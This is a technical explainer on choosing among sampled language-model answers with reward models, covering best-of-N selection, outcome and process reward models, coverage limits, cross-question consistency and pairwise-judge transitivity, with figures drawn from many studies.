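# Choosing among sampled answers with a reward model: what picking the highest score can and cannot guarantee

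## Reward models and best-of-N selection

Best-of-N selection is a method for getting better answers from a language model without changing the model. A program puts the same question to the model, called the generator, N times. Each sampled answer, together with any reasoning it shows, is a candidate. A second model, the reward model, gives each candidate a numerical score, and the program returns the candidate with the highest score. The reward model learns from judged examples, such as people's choices between pairs of answers or a record of which answers turned out right.

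A reward model is one kind of verifier, meaning anything that scores, accepts or rejects candidates. Test suites and proof checkers are also verifiers, but their verdicts come from running code or checking a proof. A reward model's score is a proxy for a candidate's true quality, which is how well it gives the user what they want, such as a correct answer or a faithful summary. The score and the true quality can differ. Best-of-N selection guarantees only that no other candidate scored higher than the one it returns. For that candidate to be correct, or good in any other respect, the generator must have produced a good candidate among the N and the reward model must have given it the highest score.

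### Sampling, scoring, choosing

A language model generates an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. The sampling program draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Because the draws are random, two runs on the same prompt can produce different answers. In mathematics, an early difference, such as which quantity to call x, can lead to a different method and result.

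A setting called temperature controls how much the sampled answers vary. At temperature 0, the program always picks the most probable token, so all N runs produce essentially the same text, leaving nothing to select from. Higher temperatures make it more likely to pick less probable tokens. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used temperature 0 to generate one answer per problem and 0.7 to generate a hundred.

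With a source of varied answers in hand, the procedure has three steps:

1. Draw N candidates, y₁ to y_N, independently from the generator for the prompt x.
2. Run the reward model on each candidate to get a score r(x, yᵢ).
3. Return the candidate with the largest score.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) showed their human labelers a problem about a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. The problem asks for the numerator, which is 14. Suppose four candidates end in 14, 12, 14 and 20, and a reward model scores them 0.62, 0.71, 0.55 and 0.18. Best-of-4 selection returns 12 because it has the highest score, even though two candidates agree on 14 and 0.71 is only slightly higher than 0.62. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every score or adding 10 to each would not change the choice.

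### What a reward model learns from

To build most reward models, developers take a pretrained language model, add a small component that outputs a single number, and continue training it on judged answers.

For tasks without an answer key, people compare answers. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, hired labelers to look at pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post and pick the better one, and released about 65,000 such comparisons. Write y_w for the summary the labeler preferred and y_l for the other. Training adjusts the reward model to make the following loss small on average over the pairs:

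$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, published in 1952. Under that model, the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two points means about 88%. The loss on a pair is 0.13 if the reward model scores the preferred summary two points higher than the other and 2.13 if it scores it two points lower, so a pair in the wrong order has a larger effect on training.

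The formula uses only differences between scores, so the data cannot fix a zero point. Liu and colleagues note that adding the same constant to every score leaves the fit unchanged. The constant can even differ between prompts, since each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. The judgments behind the scores are also noisy. On a sample of these comparisons, the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

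Mathematics problems usually do have an answer key, and a program can then do the judging. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a generator on GSM8K, their collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and marked each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. Their reward model learned to output v, an estimate of the probability that a solution is correct. With z = 1 for a correct solution and z = 0 for an incorrect one, the usual loss for such labels is the cross-entropy:

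$$\text{loss} = -\big[z\log v+(1-z)\log(1-v)\big]$$

This loss grows steeply for confident errors. Giving a wrong solution a probability of 0.6 produces a loss of 0.92, and giving it 0.9 produces a loss of 2.30. Cobbe and colleagues trained with squared error and found that switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference. Marking solutions by their final answer takes little effort, but a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning also gets the label "correct".

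### One score per solution, or one per step

An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole solution and is usually trained on labels that mark whether the final answer is correct. Lightman and colleagues used the model's prediction at the last token as the score. During training, their model made a prediction after every token, a design they took from Cobbe and colleagues, who had found that a model trained this way eventually outperformed one that predicted only at the end.

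A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Lightman and colleagues paid people to label solution steps as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake, and released about 800,000 labels covering 75,000 solutions. Best-of-N selection requires a single number per candidate, so using a process reward model also requires a rule for combining the step scores.

If each step score is the probability that the step is correct, the product of the scores estimates the chance that every step is correct. Taking the minimum instead scores a solution by its weakest step. Lightman and colleagues used both rules to choose among 1,860 solutions per problem, and solved 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. Although these averages are close, the two rules can rank a particular pair of candidates differently. A solution with three steps at 0.90 each has a product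 of 0.73 and a minimum of 0.90, while one with ten steps at 0.95 each has a product of 0.60 and a minimum of 0.95. The shorter solution therefore ranks higher under the product but lower under the minimum.

The choice of rule matters more when the labels are generated automatically. Human step labels are expensive, so many developers cut a solution off after a given step, have a language model finish it several times, and record how often the completions reach the right answer. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue that a score learned from such labels predicts success from that point onward rather than judging the step itself. Predictions at successive steps depend on one another, so multiplying them makes little sense, and the prediction at the last step already takes the whole solution into account. In their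 tests, the last-step score worked best for reward models trained on these labels, while the product and the minimum of the step scores worked better when the labels came from people or from a language model acting as judge.

Researchers still have not settled on one rule for combining step scores. *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling* (2025) averages them. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) multiplies them for models that classify steps as right or wrong and takes the minimum for models that output unbounded numbers. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses only the final step's score. A best-of-N result for a process reward model therefore depends on both the model and the combining rule.

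A generative verifier is a language model that writes an assessment before giving its score or verdict. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) recast reward modeling as next-token prediction. In *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, V, Rathee and Anand (2025) describe using the probability that the model assigns to the words of its verdict as the score. Generative verifiers differ in how much they write. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains one version that answers only yes or no, one that adds a verdict on every step, and one that writes a rationale before each step's verdict.

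A single score can also combine step labels with a final verdict. In *PRISM* (2026), a verifier marks each step +1, 0 or −1 and then judges the final answer. A candidate judged correct scores at least 0.5, and more if a larger share of its steps are clean. Step quality therefore affects the ranking only among candidates with the same verdict.

### Ranking and acceptance

Best-of-N selection ranks N candidate answers and returns the one with the highest score, even if all N are wrong and all N scored badly. With acceptance, a verifier instead checks each candidate against a fixed standard and may reject them all. The system can then draw more samples, pass the question to a person, or decline to answer.

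Best-of-N selection is commonly called "rejection sampling", which obscures the fact that it always returns an answer. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) used the term for a system that sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers and kept the top-ranked one.

A threshold turns a reward model into an acceptance test, at least formally. The threshold is hard to choose for a preference-trained model because its scores have no zero point. A candidate that scores 1.3 would probably beat one that scores 0.3 on the same prompt, but both could be poor. A threshold is easier to choose for a model trained on correct/incorrect labels, since its output is a probability. A cutoff of 0.9 then has a clear meaning if about nine in ten candidates that score 0.9 are correct, which is not always the case. Lightman and colleagues found that their large process reward model slightly overestimated the chance that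 a step was correct. When they used it to label steps for smaller models, they counted a step as wrong if the model gave it at least a 20% chance of being wrong.

Working systems often use an external check to filter answers and a scoring model to rank them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) describes a setup for repairing software in which the model makes several attempts in parallel. The system discards any patch that breaks the visible regression tests in the code repository, and an internal scoring model then picks one of the remaining patches.

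### Coverage

No selection rule can return a correct answer that the generator never produced. Coverage is the chance that at least one of the N candidates is correct. If each candidate is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then all N are wrong with probability (1−p)^N, and

$$\text{coverage} = 1-(1-p)^N$$

A generator that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts has a coverage of 1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81 with 32 candidates. Even very low success rates can be enough if N is large. One example that Lightman and colleagues chose to display is a trigonometry problem that their generator solved about once in a thousand attempts. At that rate, 1,860 candidates have about an 84% chance of including a correct one, and in this case the reward model ranked a correct solution first.

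The formula applies to one question at a time, and using an average success rate in it overestimates the chance of success. If half the questions in a test have p = 0.5 and the other half have p = 0, the average is 0.25, and the formula gives 90% with eight candidates. The true figure is just under 50%, because more samples don't help with questions the generator cannot solve.

Coverage, the share of questions for which at least one candidate has the right final answer, is an upper limit on the accuracy of selection, and actual reward models stay below it. Zhang and colleagues drew eight candidates per question from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on seven benchmarks. Coverage averaged 74.7%, and the best reward model they tested picked a right answer for 69.3% of questions. In the 5.4% of questions that make up the difference, it scored a wrong answer above every right one.

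### From summaries to school mathematics

Generating several outputs and reranking them is older than large language models; *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling* cites work by Charniak and Johnson from 2005. Researchers at OpenAI developed the present form in 2020 and 2021. Stiennon and colleagues mainly used their reward model to train a summarizer, but they also used best-of-N selection to compare the reward model with ROUGE, a standard metric that counts word overlap with a reference summary. Selecting by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner, and at a clearly lower level of human preference, than selecting by reward model.

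Cobbe and colleagues applied the method to problems with right and wrong answers. They sampled 100 solutions per test problem and returned the one their verifier ranked highest. This let a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperform a 175-billion-parameter model that gave a single answer, a gain they estimated was equivalent to a roughly 30-fold increase in model size. Accuracy rose with the number of solutions sampled, up to about 400 per problem, and then began to fall.

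Two months later, Nakano and colleagues applied best-of-N selection to long answers researched on the web. Their system, a version of GPT-3 with a text-based browser, answered questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". People preferred its best-of-64 answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the forum's top-voted answers 69% of the time.

### Selecting with a reward model and training on one

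The same reward model can also serve as the training signal in reinforcement learning, where the generator's parameters change so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Stiennon and colleagues trained their summarizer on a modified reward:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here π_RL is the model in training, π_SFT is the model before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of a penalty for drifting from π_SFT. One purpose of the penalty is to keep outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Best-of-N selection has no such term because every candidate comes from the unchanged generator. It also uses only the order of the scores, whereas this training objective depends on their size.

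A one-time run of reinforcement learning on the 6.7-billion-parameter summarizer took about 320 GPU-days, and generating each summary afterwards took no more compute than before. Best-of-N selection needs no further training, but it requires generating and scoring N answers for every question.

Nakano and colleagues compared best-of-64 selection with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model and starting model for both. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to the starting model's answers 68% of the time, while they preferred the reinforcement-learned model's answers to the starting model's 58% of the time. Among the likely reasons they gave for the gap were that selection used far more computation per question, that 64 attempts let the system visit many more websites and evaluate the findings in hindsight, and that the reward model had been trained mostly on the kind of answers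 selection produces. Combining the two methods added little. Reinforcement learning makes a model's outputs less varied, so selection has a narrower range of answers to choose from.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Anthropic reported using selection at a much larger scale, mostly for benchmark results. *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, with a learned scoring model and computation equivalent to 256 independent samples. It adds that the deployed model did not offer this mode. Three months later, the setup with regression tests and a scoring model raised Claude Opus 4 from 72.5% to 79.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 72.7% to 80.2%. Anthropic gives no separate figures for the two stages, so the gain cannot be credited to the scoring model alone. Interconnects'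 *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code*, a newsletter analysis, quotes fine print in which Anthropic says an internal scoring model also chose the answers behind its higher results on three other benchmarks, and objects that users had no access to that configuration.

All Hands AI, which develops the coding agent OpenHands, published a similar method. Its system discards patches that fail regression and reproduction tests, then picks the remaining attempt that a trained critic scores highest. Its result on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60.6% with one attempt to 66.4% with five.

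*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives learned reward models a supplementary role in training, where they add partial credit and step-level feedback when checks on the final outcome are sparse. Researchers also use best-of-N selection to evaluate reward models. Lightman and colleagues argued that a more reliable reward model will pick the correct solution more often, and they tested theirs on 500 problems held out from the MATH benchmark. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) still ranks reward models by their average best-of-N accuracy on MATH500, for N from 8 to 128.

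## Correct answers, valid reasoning and consistent answers

People use "logical" to describe several different qualities of an answer, and the highest-scoring candidate can lack any of them. A final answer is correct if it matches the truth, however the response reached it. Reasoning is valid if each step follows from the premises and the earlier steps. A response is free of contradiction if no two of its claims exclude each other. Answers to several related questions are consistent if they do not contradict one another.

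The number 91 equals 7 × 13, so it is not prime. Here are four possible responses to the question "Is 91 prime?":

| Response | Correct answer | Valid steps | Free of contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 = 7 × 13, so 91 is not prime. | yes | yes | yes |
| 91 is odd, so 91 is not prime. | yes | no | yes |
| Every odd number between 10 and 100 that is not a multiple of 3 or 5 is prime. 91 is one of them, so 91 is prime. | no | yes | yes |
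| 91 is prime, because it is odd. 91 = 7 × 13. Final answer: not prime. | yes | no | no |

The response "91 is odd, so 91 is not prime" reaches the right answer by an invalid step, since many odd numbers are prime. The response about odd numbers between 10 and 100 reasons validly from a false premise (49, 77 and 91 are exceptions) and reaches a wrong answer. Valid steps guarantee a correct answer only if the premises are true. Labels based on the final answer alone would not distinguish the first two responses.

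The last response contradicts itself even though its final line is right. Under the working definition in *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a response contradicts itself if it makes two claims about the same thing under the same conditions that cannot both be true, and withdraws neither. A response that calls 91 prime, then finds the factor 7 and withdraws the first claim, therefore does not contradict itself. One of the paper's examples of a contradiction is a response that identifies an artifact as a bronze *zun* but gives "bronze *ding*", a different kind of vessel, as its final answer.

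Checking whether a model is consistent across questions requires comparing its responses. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) reports that Macaw, a question-answering model, answered yes to "Is a sparrow a bird?" and "Does a bird have feet?" but no to "Does a sparrow have feet?" The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a simpler case, in which Llama-2 70B answered "true" when asked whether an albatross is an organism and also when asked whether it is not one.

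True statements never conflict, so a set of correct answers is always consistent. But consistent answers can still be wrong. For example, the claims that 91 is prime and that it has no divisor other than 1 and itself are consistent, but both are false. A contradiction reveals an error even without an answer key, as Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. In their example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives less, at least one forecast is wrong, but the contradiction does not show which.

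### Why separate selection cannot enforce consistency

Suppose a system answers two related questions, x₁ and x₂, by best-of-N selection. It makes two choices:

$$\hat y_1=\arg\max_{y} r(x_1,y),\qquad \hat y_2=\arg\max_{y} r(x_2,y)$$

Neither expression contains both answers. The choice for x₁ stays the same whatever the system chooses for x₂, even when the two answers contradict each other. Drawing more candidates does not help by itself, because it makes each list longer but the system still chooses from each list separately.

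Suppose a reward model scores candidate answers to two questions. For "Is 91 prime?", "yes" scores 0.8 and "no" scores 0.7. For "Does 91 have a divisor other than 1 and itself?", "yes" scores 0.9 and "no" scores 0.6. Picking the highest-scoring answer to each question separately gives "yes" to both, which is a contradiction. A joint rule adds the two scores for each pair of answers, discards the contradictory pairs, and picks the remaining pair with the highest total. The last column shows the totals if only the score of "yes" to the second question changes, from 0.9 to 0.65.

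| Prime? | Other divisor? | Status of the pair | Total | Total after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | contradictory | 1.70 | 1.45 |
| no | yes | consistent, both true | 1.60 | 1.35 |
| yes | no | consistent, both false | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| no | no | contradictory | 1.30 | 1.30 |

With the original scores, joint selection returns no and yes, and both answers are right. After the change, it returns yes and no, and both are wrong. Separate selection would still return yes and yes, with one answer right, so enforcing consistency lowers accuracy from one out of two to zero.

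Joint selection switches whichever answer lowers the total score less. Switching the first answer lowers the total by 0.1 in both cases, while switching the second lowers it by 0.3 in the original example and by 0.05 after the change. The outcome depends on the size of these drops, whereas ordinary best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores. Adding a constant to every score for one question still doesn't affect the choice, because every pair includes exactly one answer to that question. Multiplying the scores can change it. If the reward model's scores for the first question were four times as large, switching that answer would lower the total by 0.4, and joint selection would get the original example wrong too. Joint selection therefore needs a given difference in score to mean the same thing for every question.

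Selecting the answer to each question separately can still produce consistent answers as a by-product of accuracy. If two yes/no questions are logically equivalent and a system gets each right 90% of the time, independently, its answers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. Another option is to put both questions in one prompt and treat each pair of answers as a single candidate. The reward model can then give contradictory pairs a lower score, but the selection rule doesn't require it to.

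### Contradictions in accurate models

A model can answer most single questions correctly and still contradict itself often. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, built 350 families of five questions, spread evenly over seven kinds of reasoning. Each family has a base question and four reformulations whose answers follow from the same facts. For example, a base question asks whether the ground is wet, given the rule that the ground is wet if it is raining and the fact that it is raining. One reformulation replaces the rule with its contrapositive, "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining." Another asks whether the ground is *not* wet, so the correct answer changes from yes to no.

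In April 2026, GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but got all five questions right in only 86.6% of families. GPT-5.4-mini had the same base accuracy but a family score of 60.3%, while o4-mini, a model optimized for reasoning, scored 98.6% and 96.9%. GPT-5.4-mini stayed correct on 98.7% of the pairs that reworded a question in the passive voice, compared with 72.4% of the pairs that used its contrapositive.

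Gu and Chen call the family score "consistency", but a family passes only if all five answers are correct, so five wrong answers that fit together would fail. If every question were as easy as the base question and errors were independent, 98.9% accuracy would give a family score of about 94.6%. GPT-5.4 scored 86.6% because some reformulations were harder. Turning up its reasoning setting did not change this overall score. It improved from 50% to 94% on families with stacked negations but fell from 92% to 20% on families about "all" and "some", where it wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions.

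These figures measure generators alone, since each model gave one answer per question and no reward model chose among candidates. Selection could raise or lower the family score, depending on how well the reward model scores answers to the reformulated questions.

Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, tested a selection rule based on voting rather than a reward model. Their benchmark has 390 case files, each a set of premises about something like a schedule or access rights, with bundles of about five related questions. The model labels each queried statement as entailed by the premises, contradicted by them, or unknown. A bundle counts as consistent if a logic solver finds that the model's answers can all hold together with the premises. Taking a majority vote over 20 samples, separately for each question, raised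 DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86, but raised the share of consistent bundles only from 0.56 to 0.63. Like separate best-of-N selection, voting leaves contradictions in place because it considers only the candidates for one question at a time.

Contradictions also occur in systems far stronger than any human. Fluri and colleagues tested the chess engine Leela Chess Zero on 200,000 random positions without pawns, where rotating or mirroring the board cannot affect the outcome. On a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), its evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of positions.

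Using one model as both generator and verifier does not guarantee that its judgments will match its answers either. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) checked this match for ten models in 3,951 cases. Gemini 3 and GPT-4o were almost perfectly consistent on several tests about concepts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much less consistent on closely related ones.

### Choosing a compatible set of answers

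To select answers jointly, a system needs a score for each answer, a list of which answers conflict, and a way to search for the best compatible set. Researchers often use a weighted MaxSAT solver for the search. The solver takes weighted logical statements and looks for the assignment of true and false values that minimizes the total weight of the violated statements.

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, used such a solver to correct Macaw's true/false answers to simple statements about 85 animals and plants. They supplied 2,612 constraints, such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail", each with a penalty for breaking it. Overruling one of Macaw's answers also carried a penalty, based on Macaw's confidence in that answer. In one case, Macaw had answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. It had also answered that a pine is a tree, so rejecting "plant" would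 have broken further constraints, and the solver rejected "vertebrate" instead. Across the test, F1 (a measure of accuracy that suits data with few true statements) rose from 69.3 to 85.8, and the corrected answers satisfied about 95% of the constraints that applied.

The solver also changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Macaw had correctly rejected "a rat is a cat", but it had accepted that rats have tails and catch mice. Several weak constraints linked those properties to cats, and together they outweighed the correct answer. Constraints of the form "if X is a dog, then X has a tail" can also be satisfied trivially by calling every statement false, because then no condition applies. Kassner and colleagues discouraged this by adding weaker constraints in the other direction, such as "if X has a tail, then X is a dog, a cat or another animal on a list".

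Writing constraints by hand limits the method to topics that someone has prepared. ConCoRD, the system that Mitchell and colleagues built, estimates them with an entailment model, which reads two statements and predicts whether one implies or contradicts the other. The system works in four steps:

1. Take several candidate answers to each question from the generator, with their probabilities.
2. Turn each question and answer into a statement, such as "Tbilisi is the capital of Georgia".
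3. Run the entailment model on pairs of statements.
4. Use a MaxSAT solver to choose exactly one answer per question.

Write p_i for the generator's probability for the answer chosen for question i, and q_k for the entailment model's confidence in a predicted relation k. Leaving aside a refinement for entailments, the solver looks for the choice that maximizes

$$\prod_{i}\left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{\beta}\times\prod_{k\ \text{violated}}(1-q_k)^{1-\beta}$$

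The first product is larger when the generator gives the chosen answers higher probabilities. The second shrinks whenever the chosen answers violate a relation, and it shrinks more if the entailment model is confident. With β = 1 the system selects each answer separately, without using the relations, and with β = 0 it uses only the relations. Taking logarithms turns the first product into a sum of scores, as in the example with 91, so reward-model scores could replace the generator's probabilities. In one illustration, "Tbilisi" is the most probable answer for the capitals of both Afghanistan and Georgia. The entailment model detects the conflict, and the solver changes the answer for Afghanistan to Kabul.

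On the BeliefBank questions, ConCoRD raised the F1 of Macaw-Large from 0.831 to 0.914 and its consistency from 0.835 to 0.920. When Mitchell and colleagues replaced the solver's estimated constraints with hand-collected ones, the answers became more consistent (0.934) but less accurate (F1 of 0.862). With a larger version of Macaw, ConCoRD made 723 changes for the better and 277 for the worse.

Most of the added computation comes from running the entailment model. Ten questions with four candidates each give 720 pairs of candidates from different questions, and twice as many calls if each pair is run in both orders. There are 4¹⁰, or about a million, ways to choose one answer per question, but the solver took under 20 milliseconds per question on average in these experiments. The best entailment model varied by task, and β needed tuning on questions with known answers.

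Checking pairs can also miss a conflict among three answers. Any two of the claims "a sparrow is a bird", "all birds have feet" and "a sparrow has no feet" are compatible, but all three cannot be true. An entailment model may still catch the conflict when checking pairs if it has learned that birds have feet. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) instead has a language model judge small groups of claims, then deletes the fewest claims needed to remove at least one from every conflicting group it found. Deletion restores consistency but loses information, and the deleted claim may be the true one. In the contradictory pair about 91, removing either answer would resolve the contradiction.

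Salla and colleagues use a solver to check a whole bundle. A language model translates each answer into a formal statement, and the solver tests whether it fits the premises and the earlier answers. If it does not, the solver identifies a set of conflicting answers, and the language model proposes a revision. With this repair step, DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.85 accuracy and gave consistent answers in 94% of bundles. Voting on each question separately reached 0.86 accuracy but gave consistent answers in only 63% of bundles. The repair method took 1.55 times as long as answering each question once, while voting took 2.75 times as long. Salla and colleagues also describe a variant closer to best-of-N selection. This variant samples several answers to each question, discards those that conflict with earlier answers, and votes among the rest.

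The method depends on the translation into logic, which was right in about 93% of 100 sampled cases. Its repairs also favor earlier answers, whether or not they are right. A model could also avoid contradictions by answering "unknown" to everything, but Salla and colleagues found that the share of such answers hardly changed.

Showing the generator its own earlier answers takes less computation than running a solver. When Kassner and colleagues added three relevant earlier answers to each new question, the F1 score of their generator, Macaw, rose from 69.3 to 79.5. But this method can also spread early mistakes. When shown its own wrong answer that a poodle is not a mammal, Macaw changed its correct answer that a poodle is a dog.

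### Rankings from scores and from pairwise judges

Researchers also use "consistency" to describe how a verifier ranks the candidates for a single question. A ranking is transitive if A ranks above C whenever A ranks above B and B above C. A reward model that gives each candidate one number always produces a transitive ranking, even if the scores are badly wrong, because r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(C) imply r(A) > r(C). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the leads also add up, so if A leads B by one point and B leads C by one point, A has a predicted 88% chance of beating C.

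A pairwise judge is a language model that reads two answers and picks the better one. Its verdicts need not be consistent with each other, so it can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. With these verdicts, any of the three answers can win a knockout contest, depending on which two meet first. If A meets B first, A beats B and then loses to C, so C wins the contest. Similarly, A wins the contest if B meets C first, and B wins it if C meets A first.

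Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, measure three properties of such judges:

- Transitivity is the share of sampled groups of candidates in which the verdicts contain no cycle.
- Commutativity is the share of pairs for which the judge picks the same candidate after the two swap places in the prompt.
- Negation invariance is the share of pairs for which the judge reverses its choice when the question is negated, for example from "which is better?" to "which is worse?"

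Five candidates require ten comparisons, which can come out in 1,024 ways. Only 120 of these are consistent with a ranking, so a judge that chose at random would be transitive about 12% of the time. When comparing summaries, Deepseek-chat-v2 scored 93.1% on transitivity over five candidates, 72.8% on commutativity and 84.9% on negation invariance. Asking it to reason step by step before each verdict lowered transitivity to 79.4%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model applies different standards to different comparisons when it writes out its reasoning. A reward model that scores candidates one at a time passes the transitivity and commutativity tests automatically, provided its scores stay fixed.

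How often judges break transitivity depends on the model and on how similar the candidates are. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo did so in 4% to 8% of cases, with the highest rate when the answers came from three similarly capable models. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so in 21% to 23%. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Many other violations involve ties, as when a judge calls A equal to B and B equal to C but prefers A to C. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) found no strict cycles in GPT-5.4 mini and nano, but many violations involving ties. Swapping the order of the two texts changed 20% to 27% of those models' verdicts.

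*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the test closest to best-of-N selection. For each of 650 questions, judges compared every pair of six answers sampled from the same model, in both orders. On these difficult comparisons, even GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro were inconsistent in their preferences in nearly a quarter of cases.

A model can also give scores that conflict with its own comparisons. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-70B rate answers from 1 to 5 and compare them in pairs. The two methods disagreed in 23.32% of cases, for example when the lower-rated answer won the comparison. They attribute much of this to the coarse scale, which gives the same rating to answers of different quality. Using a finer scale and averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, reduced the conflicts to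 14.89%.

Consistent verdicts are only a weak sign of accurate ones. Brocai and Becker compared six judges with human rankings of school texts and student essays. Across the twelve combinations of judge and text collection, consistency under swapping correlated at 0.56 with the accuracy of the ranking, which was not statistically significant in so small a sample. For pairs that humans had ranked far apart, the correlation was 0.90. Swapping mostly changed verdicts on texts of similar quality, and such errors do little harm to a ranking of the whole collection. They matter more in best-of-N selection, which uses only the top-ranked answer, because two solutions that differ by one minus sign can look almost equally good when only one is right.

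*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple example to show that a transitive ranking can carry no information. A program that shuffles the candidates at random and answers every comparison according to the shuffled order never produces a cycle. Repeating the procedure would reveal the randomness, since each run gives a new order, but it would not reveal a mistake that a judge makes every time. For example, a reward model that scored responses by their length would be transitive, unaffected by the order of presentation, and stable from run to run. Of the four responses about 91 in the first table, it would pick the longest, which is the only one with a wrong final answer. A transitive ranking for each question also doesn't prevent contradictions between questions. In the two-question example, the scores rank the candidates for each question transitively, but the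 two top answers contradict each other.

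## What reward models respond to in a solution

A reward model's score could depend on whether the solution fits the problem, how the solution looks, whether the final answer is right, or whether the reasoning is valid. Good solutions tend to do well on all of these, so a reward model can select well without anyone knowing which it relies on. To find out, researchers change one part of the input, keep the rest the same, and compare the scores.

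### Taking away the question

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) measured how the scores of four open reward models for mathematics changed when the input was altered. Three were process reward models and one was an outcome reward model, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers deleted the question, the first half of the steps, the second half, or everything except the final answer. They also paired solutions with questions from other problems and replaced the numbers in questions with random ones. Deleting the question changed the scores least. Deleting all the steps changed them far more, and so did changing the numbers in the question, especially on the grade-school problems of GSM8K.

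They then ran best-of-8 selection on the altered inputs. A small generator, Llama-3.2 1B, wrote the candidates. Without selection, it averaged 24.8% on four mathematics benchmarks. With selection, it averaged:

| Input to the reward model | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Question deleted | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| First half of the steps deleted | 32.2% | 30.8% |
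| Second half of the steps deleted | 32.6% | 29.7% |
| Question from another problem | 24.0% | 23.2% |

Xu and colleagues concluded that reward models score solutions mainly on coherence, and not really on whether they solve the problem. The table supports only part of this conclusion.

A solution usually restates much of the question. In the fraction problem from Lightman and colleagues, the denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. A typical solution starts by writing x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. Someone who has never seen the question can check that this gives 5x = 6x − 14 and x = 14, but not whether the equation matches the problem. A candidate that swaps the 3 and the 7 and writes x/(7x − 3) = 2/5 gets x = 2/3 by equally valid algebra. Deleting the question from the reward model's input should therefore hurt selection mainly when candidates misstate the problem,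 and a small drop in accuracy doesn't mean that the model wasn't using the question.

With the complete input, the outcome reward model improved the generator's accuracy by 10.4 points. Without the question, the improvement was only 7.4 points, so deleting the question removed 29% of the gain. Deleting half of the steps removed about as much. For the process reward model, deleting the question removed 23% of the gain, and deleting the second half of the steps removed 40%.

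The results with swapped questions count against the conclusion. A reward model that scored only the coherence of the solution would give the same scores whatever question came with it, and selection would still work. Instead, the whole gain disappeared. A perfect reward model would also lose the whole gain, because every candidate would be a wrong answer to the swapped-in question, so all would score near zero and the choice among them would be close to random. Changing the numbers in a question also makes most correct solutions incorrect, so a large change in score is the right response.

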